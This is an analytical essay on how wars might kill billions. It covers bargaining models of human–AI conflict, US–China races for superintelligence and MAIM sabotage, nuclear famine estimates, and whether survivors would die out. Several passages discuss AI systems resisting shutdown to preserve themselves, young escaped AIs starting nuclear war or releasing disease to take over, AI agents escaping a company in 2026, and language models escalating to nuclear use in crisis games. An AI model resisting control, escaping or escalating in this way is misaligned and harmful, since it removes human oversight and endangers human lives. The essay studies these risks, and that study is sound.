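Humans and AIs might agree about each side's odds of winning and still fight because those odds are changing. AIs are likely to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power. They may also gain some abilities suddenly, or help to design their own successors. Humans then have to consider whether the AIs will keep a deal once they no longer need it.

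For example, suppose the disputed resources yield 1 unit a year for ten years, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that yield. Humanity has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance in any later year. A war now has an expected value to humanity of 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 units.

If humanity keeps the peace, the AIs could hand over everything they have this year. But from next year they could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year by fighting, so they would leave humans at most 0.36. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (9 × 0.36) = 4.24 to humanity. The AIs could promise more, but nothing would make them keep the promise. Humanity does better by attacking now, and if the AIs foresee the attack, they have a reason to strike first.

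This is a preventive war with the same logic as de Garis's "time window", except that humans attack the machines instead of the people who build them. Goldstein, who doesn't cite de Garis, adds that some of the obvious compromises would make matters worse. If the two sides argue about whether AIs may improve themselves, letting them improve a little makes them a little stronger in the next dispute. An off switch has the same problem in reverse, since an AI that accepts one gives up most of its bargaining power.

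The argument is strongest when power changes in large jumps. If it changes gradually, the two sides can keep adjusting their deal. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and measuring them better. A cap would first require humans to agree among themselves, which states racing to build AI already struggle to do.

### Why the war might not stay limited

The third problem affects the death toll most directly. Countries at war usually limit how they fight. They may spare cities, avoid nuclear weapons, or stop at a river. The economist Thomas Schelling called such conspicuous limits *focal points*. They work because each side recognizes them and expects the other to do so, often without any communication between them.

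Goldstein models the choice as a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. With these numbers, limiting the war is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Goldstein argues that a war between humans and AIs may lack some of the limits that restrain wars between governments. A government spares enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but AIs may have no civilians or cities. Their data centres may also be in the middle of human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people. Goldstein doesn't estimate deaths, but a war without these limits could kill a billion people, because both sides might have little reason to stop earlier.

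Goldstein probably overstates how little AIs would have to lose. AIs of roughly human ability would need computers, power stations, chip factories and people to maintain them, and humans could threaten all of these. One of Goldstein's own suggestions relies on such threats. It adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for published "price lists", and would match each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. Another suggestion is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there is a border to fight over.

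AIs also might not form a single side in a war. Goldstein argues that they could do so without a government, perhaps by organizing through online votes and shared funds or by fighting as rebels inside a weak state. But AIs that belong to rival companies and countries may have as little in common with one another as with humans. People would also have AIs fighting for them. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an escaped AI's owners would probably still have its code and could send a copy to hunt it.

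### Could control cause the war?

In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that the best-known writers on AI risk concentrate on machines that pursue their assigned goals in harmful ways, and neglect a machine that comes to see humans as a threat to its existence and sets out to eliminate them. If humans and an AGI could each destroy the other, he thinks the result might be all-out war. Most work on AI safety looks for ways to keep an AGI under human control, but Totschnig thinks these attempts might help to bring about such a war.

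A somewhat different version of the argument appeared before Goldstein's, in Totschnig's (2023) conference abstract *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, which lists "prisoner's dilemma" as a keyword. In that game, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. In Goldstein's game about limiting a war, a side that trusts the other has no reason to attack. If the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma, trust won't be enough, and somebody has to change what each side gains by attacking.

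The charge of neglect goes too far, since Sotala and Yampolskiy had already reported the argument that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, and Turchin and Denkenberger list an AI that kills everyone to remove the danger humans pose. The warning about control is more interesting, because an AI that humans can switch off only if they act in time has a reason to prevent them from doing so.

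Giving up control would not obviously be safer, though. People would then depend on a machine whose goals they don't know how to set. Reliable control would prevent the war, and so would an AI that didn't resist being switched off. The warning applies to control strong enough to threaten an AI but too weak to stop it.

Alternatively, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AGIs basic private-law rights. An AGI that could own property and make contracts would gain from trade with humans, and would lose those gains in a war. Salib and Goldstein call these rights a necessary foundation for other rules, but accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

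Sotala and Yampolskiy had raised a serious problem with relying on trade. Trade protects people only while they produce more than they cost, or while AIs respect their property for some other reason. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines replaced them. A horse could still have found work at some wage, but that wage no longer covered its feed. An AI strong enough to remove its human partners might also replace them with better ones. Rights of this kind therefore look most useful in the early years, when AIs still need a lot from people.

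### Would a superintelligence need a war?

A superintelligence might defeat humans with little effort. Goldstein accepts this and limits the argument to AIs of roughly human power, because theories of strategy don't apply when one side is vastly stronger. De Garis also conceded that humans would have no chance in a war against artilects. Such a conflict might kill everyone, but it would be closer to an extermination than a war.

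Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI able to build its own microscopic machines could probably take over the world without harming anyone. They see more danger of crude violence from a young AI that is in hiding, short of time and at risk from rivals. It might provoke a nuclear war or release a fairly simple engineered disease because it lacks more sophisticated methods. That would be a strange choice if it still depended on human power grids, but it might take the risk if its situation were desperate.

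A human–AI war in the ordinary sense therefore requires AIs that are strong enough to fight humanity but too weak to overwhelm it. This creates a tension in Goldstein's argument, because rapid self-improvement gives humans their strongest reason to attack early but also shortens the time AIs would spend in that range. If AIs went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, governments might still be arguing about whether there was a threat when they lost the chance to fight. If the change took ten or twenty years, there would be plenty of time for a war, but also for the slower adjustments that usually prevent one.

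## Could a race for superintelligent AI start a war between great powers?

A race could start such a war, because a government that expects its rival to become unbeatable may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. It's much less clear that any government would act on this reasoning against a nuclear-armed rival. The more likely danger is an attack that its planners intend to keep small.

### Why governments fight when a deal would be cheaper

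Political scientists devised the bargaining model, which Goldstein applies to humans and AIs, to explain wars between states. Its classic statement, James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war", gives two main reasons why governments may fight even though a deal would leave both sides better off.

One reason two governments may go to war is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to mislead the other about both. A weak state can gain by bluffing, and a strong state may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, an army that reveals a hole in the enemy's air-defence software gives the enemy a chance to fix it. The two sides therefore can't settle their disagreement about who would win just by talking.

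AI probably makes this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability. They add that one side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computers.

Fearon's other reason, which also underlies Goldstein's preventive war, is that no higher authority can hold a rising power to the promises it makes today. In 1914, German generals expected Russia to complete a large military build-up by about 1917, and they doubted that Germany could win a war after that. Historians disagree about how much this fear drove Germany's decisions, but no Russian promise could have done much to remove it.

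An American government with superintelligence would have the same difficulty reassuring China. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers whether the United States could write a promise into the rules its AI systems follow. The systems would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a new system without that rule. Delaney thinks the United States might be unwilling to accept such strict limits. China would also need some way to check that the rules were real.

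### Fighting now to avoid being weak later

An example with invented numbers shows when this fear makes war worthwhile. Suppose two states dispute benefits worth 1 in total. The declining state has all of them now, but the present counts for only a tenth of the total and the future for the rest. It would win a war now with probability 0.5 and a later war with probability 0.05. The winner keeps everything, and fighting does the declining state harm worth *c*. A war now is therefore worth 0.5 − *c* to it.

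If the declining state waits, it keeps the present benefits, worth 0.1. After that, the rising state has to offer it only as much as it could get by fighting, which is 0.05 − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is worth

0.1 + 0.9 × max(0, 0.05 − *c*)

If *c* is above 0.05, this comes to 0.1, so war is the better choice as long as *c* is below 0.4. The declining state would accept losing up to two fifths of everything at stake to avoid a future in which it is helpless.

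Now suppose that waiting also carries a 50% chance of later destruction, perhaps because the rival loses control of its AI. If destruction counts as −1, waiting is worth 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = −0.35, and war is the better choice as long as its harm is below 0.85.

That figure assumes that a war would remove the danger no matter who won, for example by wrecking both sides' laboratories. If a victorious rival would go on to finish its AI, the limit drops to 0.625, because losing the war would leave the danger in place.

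| What the declining state expects if it waits | Value of waiting | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weakness and a 50% chance of destruction, which any war would remove | −0.35 | 0.85 |
| Weakness and a 50% chance of destruction, which only a victory would remove | −0.35 | 0.625 |

The cost *c* is an average over the ways a war could go. Suppose the cost of striking the rival's data centres would be 0.1 if the fighting stayed limited, but a nuclear war would destroy the declining state. If that state fears only weakness, it will accept up to a 21% chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. If it also sees a 50% chance of destruction and thinks any war would remove that danger, it will accept up to 54%, so it could order a strike that was more likely than not to start a nuclear war.

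Different numbers would move these limits, but a belief that waiting may be fatal always raises them. The belief doesn't have to be true.

The early Cold War is a reason not to take the model too literally. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. Several prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive war. President Truman didn't start one, although his chances of winning would never be better. Leaders also care about how their allies and voters would judge an unprovoked attack, which is easy to leave out of *c*.

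### What a rival would fear about superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, because AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into one too large for rivals to overcome. Aguirre (2025) connects this idea to war in *Keep the Future Human*, writing that major powers "will not sit idly by" if they think an adversary is developing such a technology.

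*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops the argument in most detail. It responds to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence before China gets there. Their case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But if both assumptions hold, the paper argues, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

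This argument depends on nuclear deterrence. At present, the United States would probably not attack China even if it expected to win, because China could destroy American cities in return. A superintelligence that could find China's submarines and mobile missiles, or shoot down missiles after launch, would remove that protection, so China would have to act before the United States finished building it. Katzke and Futerman reason that a less capable system would not give the United States a decisive advantage, because China could still deter an attack after it was built.

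China might begin such a war with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would prefer a limited war to mutual destruction. Katzke and Futerman think that having options less violent than a full nuclear strike could make an attack more likely, because leaders could tell themselves that it would not escalate.

Could the United States race without running this risk? Katzke and Futerman think it could only if one of three things were true:

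- Its rivals haven't grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing either, which removes the main reason for an American race.
- It can hide its progress. This is unlikely, because a project of this size needs huge amounts of electricity, long supply chains and many researchers, all of which spies can watch.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. That requires a close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

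The same reasoning creates a dilemma over spying. If China can steal the results of an American project, the United States gains little by racing, but if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

The argument works well against people who believe in a sudden and decisive lead, but it assumes that a government is either fully aware or not aware at all, when a real government would more likely be unsure. Its scientists might disagree about whether the rival's method could ever reach superintelligence, and its generals might want to see a working weapon before they risked a war. By the time everyone agreed, the chance to attack might have passed. Katzke and Futerman accept that the argument is also weaker if AI improves military power gradually, because rivals could keep up well enough to deter an attack.

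Some Americans have given China grounds for concern. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for an American lead. Rendall and colleagues thought his plan seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States built superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

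A war might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. An AI race would give the United States and China another reason to care who controls the island. Once they were fighting there, a missile strike on a data centre would seem less far-fetched. This may be a more plausible route to war than a surprise attack in peacetime, because it adds AI to a dispute that already worries both governments.

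### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from similar fears but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that the threat of sabotage could stop either superpower from trying to dominate the other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works roughly as follows:

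1. Each government watches the other's AI projects, through spies and preferably through inspections as well.
2. It makes clear what it won't tolerate. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be possible to detect.
3. If the rival begins such a project, the government sabotages it covertly, for example by corrupting the training of a new model.
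4. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and in the end to targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Each side expects this response, so neither tries to race ahead.

Under the plan, a state could respond with sabotage if it feared that a rival would use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or that the rival would lose control of one.

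Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that something like this situation is already emerging, and they want governments to make it more stable. One idea is to build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to provoke a larger war.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation were among the critics who found the comparison misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a government gains nothing by striking first and retaliates only after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike while its rival is still building superintelligence, because afterward may be too late. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, and such threats usually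 tempt governments to act early.

### Would sabotage be enough?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests MAIM against seven conditions he drew from earlier work on deterrence, and concludes that it has difficulty meeting nearly all of them.

| Condition for deterrence | Problem that MIRI finds |
|---|---|
| The rival can't get what it wants without crossing a red line | Automated AI research comes so late that there may be no time to respond |
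| Others can see when it crosses the line | AI abilities grow broadly and unpredictably, even after training |
| Both sides know where the line is | AI speeds up research by small steps, none of which clearly crosses it |
| The threatened attack would work | Sabotage would probably only delay the project |
| The attacker is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation |
| The punishment outweighs the prize | A delay costs little compared with world dominance |
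| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Caution might help, but fear or ambition might override it |

The plan is partly circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but it would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks the government could avoid this problem only by threatening something broader, such as attacks on ordinary AI projects or on targets unrelated to AI, and other states would probably resist that as blackmail.

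Doubts about whether sabotage would work matter even more for the risk of war. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. AI developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version, and they can spread their work over many sites with different equipment. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

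If covert sabotage doesn't work, a frightened government has to give up or try something more violent. It might threaten the rival's whole country, since threatening only its AI project would no longer be enough. Steps meant to limit the conflict could therefore escalate it. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips. These are easier to see and destroy, but everyone would have to forgo some benefits of advanced AI.

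In their 2025 critique, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubted that states would have enough foresight to take aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reject this in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect national security officials to understand the stakes, and they argue that even a country's allies would have reason to worry if it let AIs design their own successors, because the allies too would suffer if it lost control.

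Delaney later reviewed the debate and came to see MAIM as a serious possibility. His version assumes that the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

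Delaney doesn't estimate the chance of war, but his figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. Much of that 17% would fall short of war, since American companies might move their computers underground and carry on, or the two countries might spend years hacking each other's laboratories. But 17% is still an uncomfortably high chance of a confrontation between nuclear powers in which neither side has backed down.

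Delaney also answers some of the objections about red lines. He points out that a threat can work without an exact limit. Russia doesn't know precisely what one of its jets would have to do before NATO shot it down, but it would probably send more jets into NATO airspace if it knew NATO would never shoot. Small attacks can also reveal which actions a government really won't accept, and leave time to negotiate before larger ones.

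That depends on both governments reading the signals correctly. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether some of China's long-range missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads. China might fire a conventional one at a data centre in Texas to show restraint. American officers watching it approach would have half an hour or less to decide whether a nuclear war had begun.

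### Reasons to doubt that anyone would attack

The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and neither has ever gone to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from building something. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either doing so now over activity that looks harmless from the outside. They cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves advertisements, so an attacker would have to justify to the world why it had risked nuclear war to stop the work there.

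Fearon himself doubts that superintelligence would change the balance as much as the race argument requires. In a 2025 essay, "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", he argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. States would also still have to procure and build whatever a superintelligence designed. Delaney mentions that states can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss some. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter most governments.

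If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still defend itself and has little need for a preventive war. In the invented example, a declining state whose chance of winning stayed at 0.5 would gain by attacking early only if it also feared destruction. But his argument is reassuring only if governments believe it, since a government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless would be as quick to fire them in a crisis as one that was right. The argument is also less reassuring to a government that mainly fears a rival will lose control of its own AI.

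Leaders may also not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against an AI that escapes control. This restraint on war could disappear quickly. In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though he may have meant mostly economic success. A leader who came to believe this literally would have a new reason to attack.

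It isn't certain that both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. They worry that American talk of a race could provoke a real one.

None of these doubts makes an attack impossible. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, even though some missiles in the Soviet Union could already reach America. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. A preventive attack may be most likely then, because the government would have clear evidence of the danger and very little time to act.

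A nuclear war between the United States and China might not be a gigadeath war. The two countries have about 1.75 billion people between them, so to reach a billion deaths, the war would have to kill more than half of them, draw in other countries, or cause famine elsewhere.

### AI in nuclear decisions

A race could also make an unintended war more likely if pressure to react faster led governments to hand machines more of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that people would keep control of that decision. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024.

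Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that every nuclear power would keep to it. A weaker state might worry that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, and automation would be one way to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" for this purpose, although most accounts say it still relied on a few officers in a bunker to send the final order.

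Requiring a human to authorize any launch also leaves risks. An officer with four minutes to decide may do little more than approve a machine's recommendation to launch. That recommendation might reflect its designers' biases, passed on through the training data, or false information supplied by an enemy. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, has argued that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the American and Soviet leaders avoided.

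Payne later studied how language models behave in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model could send a signal to its opponent and choose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate the accidents of a real war.

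At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever surrendered or gave in completely to its opponent, even when it was losing.

These results are a good reason not to let such models decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which no government has said it plans to do. They are weaker evidence about a real war. The study covered only 21 games and three models, all of which newer models have surpassed. No real cities were at stake, so the models may have treated nuclear weapons as just moves in a game. Researchers would have to run the same games with people to show that the models were more reckless than human leaders. The results are most relevant to governments that might ask a model for advice in a crisis, since advice that always rules out backing down could do harm even if a person makes the decision.

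### Can the two sides hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think the superpowers can avoid the race, because each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They call this a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *t* expects 10*t* from restraint and 1 + *t* from racing. Restraint is better if *t* is above one ninth, or about 11%, so a state needs only a little trust in its rival to choose it.

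The result depends on the assumption that winning a race alone is worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman set the value this low because racing could lead to war, loss of control of the AI, or a takeover of the country by whoever controls it. A more optimistic government might value winning at 9, and would then hold back only if it were at least 50% confident that its rival wouldn't race. If it valued winning above 10, it would race whatever its rival did.

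Another of their examples shows how a careful government could still choose to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Racing looks safer, but the example leaves out the risk of war that Katzke and Futerman themselves emphasize. If racing also brought more than about an 11% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would exceed 20%, and the United States would do better to wait. It would also do better to wait if it became more than 90% confident that China would not build superintelligence.

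Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that countries could verify whether a rival is building superintelligence, because they think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few ties to the rest of the economy. MIRI's account of AI development makes this doubtful. A model that is very good at ordinary programming is likely to be good at AI research too, so a company could approach the red line while building a better product for its customers. Inspectors would probably learn more by counting chips and measuring electricity use than by asking what a project is for. Even these measurements may become less useful, since better algorithms will probably let people do more with ordinary hardware.

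Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI itself could monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let countries make promises they can't break. If so, it would weaken both of Fearon's causes of war. But the two governments would need to trust such a system before either had a decisive lead, and each would suspect one that the other had built.

Sharing safety research requires less trust, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the invented example, cutting the feared chance of destruction from 50% to 10% would lower the greatest losses at which a country would still prefer war from 0.85 to 0.49, but it would not reduce the fear of being dominated.

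The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about these risks. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides planned another exchange by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

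An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could be valuable even if they agree on little else. If AI agents escaped from an American company, as they did in July 2026, and broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick and believable explanation could prevent a mistaken response. But a channel can't assure either side that the other won't use a superintelligence against it later. That would require limits on what each side builds and a way to verify compliance, and neither government has accepted such limits.

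## Would a war that killed billions end humanity?

A war that killed billions would probably not kill everyone. Even under the worst well-known estimate for a nuclear famine, about as many people would survive as lived on Earth in 1965. The outcome of a war that killed 99% of humanity is harder to judge, because so much would depend on what the survivors did next.

| Deaths | Survivors | When the population was last that small | Years to regain 8.30 billion at 1% growth |
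|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.3 billion | About 2014 | 13 |
| 5 billion | 3.3 billion | About 1965 | 93 |
| 99% | 83 million | Very roughly 1000 BC | 460 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | Before farming | 930 |

A growth rate of 1% a year is slightly higher than today's. Before modern medicine and farming, the world's population usually grew by less than 0.1% a year, and at 0.1% it would take 83 million people about 4,600 years to grow back to 8.30 billion.

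The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about rare disasters, counts humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. To get there from 8.30 billion, a war would have to cut the population by 90% slightly more than six times in a row. Killing 99% of people amounts to two such cuts, and a gigadeath war would not complete even one. Each cut would probably also be harder than the one before, since the survivors would tend to be people who were hard to reach with weapons, such as islanders, submarine crews and Arctic herders.

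### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most of them to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

If only deaths count, he is wrong by a wide margin. A war that killed 99% of people would kill 8.2 billion, and killing everyone would add only 83 million deaths.

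Parfit's reason is that extinction would prevent future people from being born. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. If the 83 million survivors recovered only to half a billion people, with an average life of 50 years, about 10 million people would be born each year. After about 800 years, those births would outnumber the extra 8.1 billion deaths that make the 99% war look like the bigger step. If each future person counted for only a hundredth as much as someone alive today, the births would take about 80,000 years to outweigh those deaths, which is still a tiny fraction of a billion years.

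People can accept Parfit's ranking without judging outcomes by total happiness. He thought it would also appeal to those who care most about science, art and moral progress, because these may have barely begun.

The main reason to reject the ranking is the *person-affecting* view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson, who defended a version of it in 1973, wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, and the 99% war kills nearly as many.

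This fits how many people think about having children, since few believe that a couple who decide against it have wronged anyone. But it's hard to apply consistently. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child whose whole life would be agony, even though the child wouldn't otherwise exist. It isn't obvious why a terrible life should count against creating someone if a wonderful life doesn't count in favour. Parfit also pointed out that a policy that slowly ruins the planet changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people living in the ruins three centuries later would not have existed without the policy, so on a strict person-affecting view it harmed none of them. Defenders of the view have answers to both problems, but philosophers haven't settled the matter.

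In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put Parfit's comparison to members of the public. About a quarter agreed with him, but about three quarters did in a group told to assume that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. The disagreement may therefore be more about how good the future will be than about whether it counts.

Parfit's ranking also depends on the survivors eventually rebuilding, since otherwise the 99% war would cost most of the same future.

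### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the victims of a large nuclear war might starve. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2022. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes their method. The team considered six possible wars, in which burning cities would send up between 5 million tonnes of soot, for a small war between India and Pakistan, and 150 million, for an all-out war between the United States and Russia. They modelled how far the soot would cool the Earth's surface, which ranged from 1 to 16 °C, and how crops and fisheries would respond. They then used United Nations food data to work out how many calories people would have left.

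Xia's team also had to make assumptions about how people would respond. They ran the calculation with different amounts of animal feed going to humans instead. They assumed that people would waste little food and eat some of the crops now grown for fuel, and that countries would stop trading food.

In the smallest nuclear war that Xia's team simulated, the world's calorie production fell by 7% over the first five years. It fell by up to 50% in the largest war between India and Pakistan, which produced 47 million tonnes of soot, and by 90% within three to four years of a war between the United States and Russia. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone, reports the team's estimates as more than 2 billion deaths for an India-Pakistan war and more than 5 billion for a US-Russia war.

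Either would be a gigadeath war, and most of the dead would be from countries that took no part in it. The United States and Russia have fewer than 500 million people between them, so about nine in ten of the 5 billion dead would be citizens of other countries.

Even the worst of these wars leaves billions alive. Australia has enough food even in the severe scenarios, because it would rely mainly on wheat, which would grow relatively well in the cooler climate. The scenarios assume that trade stops, which would starve people in countries that import their food but protect people in countries that export it, because that food would stay at home.

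Xia acknowledges that the study simplifies a very complex food system. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which examines what people could eat with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, lists further unknowns, such as how badly the war would disrupt industry, energy and trade. More people would starve if they lost fuel and fertiliser as well as sunlight, though fewer would if they produced large amounts of food that needs little sun.

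### How much soot would rise?

The height the soot reaches matters as much as the amount. Rain and snow wash soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, the layer above, there is almost no rain and the air hardly mixes up or down, so soot can stay for years. Two equally fierce city fires could therefore have very different effects on the climate if the smoke from one stopped a few kilometres lower.

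Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated such fires in 2018 and found that much less soot would get that high. Critics replied that the simulated fire had too little fuel and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, before a firestorm could develop. Some people also suspect nuclear winter researchers of bias, because many of them have campaigned for arms control. One team of forecasters observed that it's hard to tell whether the campaigning led to the frightening results or resulted from them.

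The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, doesn't settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own, estimated no deaths, and left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people would respond. Fires in the cities of the 1940s may be a poor guide to fires in modern cities, which have different materials and safety standards. A blast can also put out flames or leave smouldering rubble that burns later.

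The committee thought many earlier studies had assumed wars larger than today's arsenals allow, with tens of thousands of powerful warheads. It proposed 2,000 warheads for a major war, and thought a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. It also recommended running the same wars through several different models, as climate scientists do with greenhouse gases.

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of four uncertain quantities: how much fuel the burning area contains, what share of it burns, how much of that becomes soot, and how much of the soot rises high enough. If an estimate of 150 million tonnes used a figure twice too high for each, the true amount would be about 9 million tonnes, not far above the smallest of Xia's scenarios, in which most people would still eat. Depending on which team is right about the soot, a nuclear war could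 kill hundreds of millions of people or several billion, but neither team predicts that it would kill everyone.

### Would the survivors die out?

People who lived through the war might still die out in the years after it. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has worked at Oxford and for 80,000 Hours, examined this in a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She concluded that a collapse of civilization would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

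1. Catastrophes are uneven, so some places escape the worst.
2. The survivors live in many separate groups.
3. They have stored food and other supplies to live on at first.
4. Before these run out, at least some groups learn to farm, fish or forage.
5. Fighting over supplies does not destroy every group.
6. A few hundred people are enough for the population to recover.

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, suggest that as few as 300 survivors could be enough to repopulate. The settlement of New Zealand offers some support. Probably a few hundred Polynesians settled there around 1300, and they had perhaps 100,000 descendants there when James Cook arrived in 1769. But unlike most people in modern cities, the settlers already knew how to fish and grow crops.

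80,000 Hours reports that Rodriguez, in the interview, doesn't believe everyone would starve during a ten-year nuclear winter. The survivors would be spread out, some near a coast where they could fish and gather seaweed, or in a country like New Zealand that nobody had reason to attack. Humanity would die out only if every group of survivors did.

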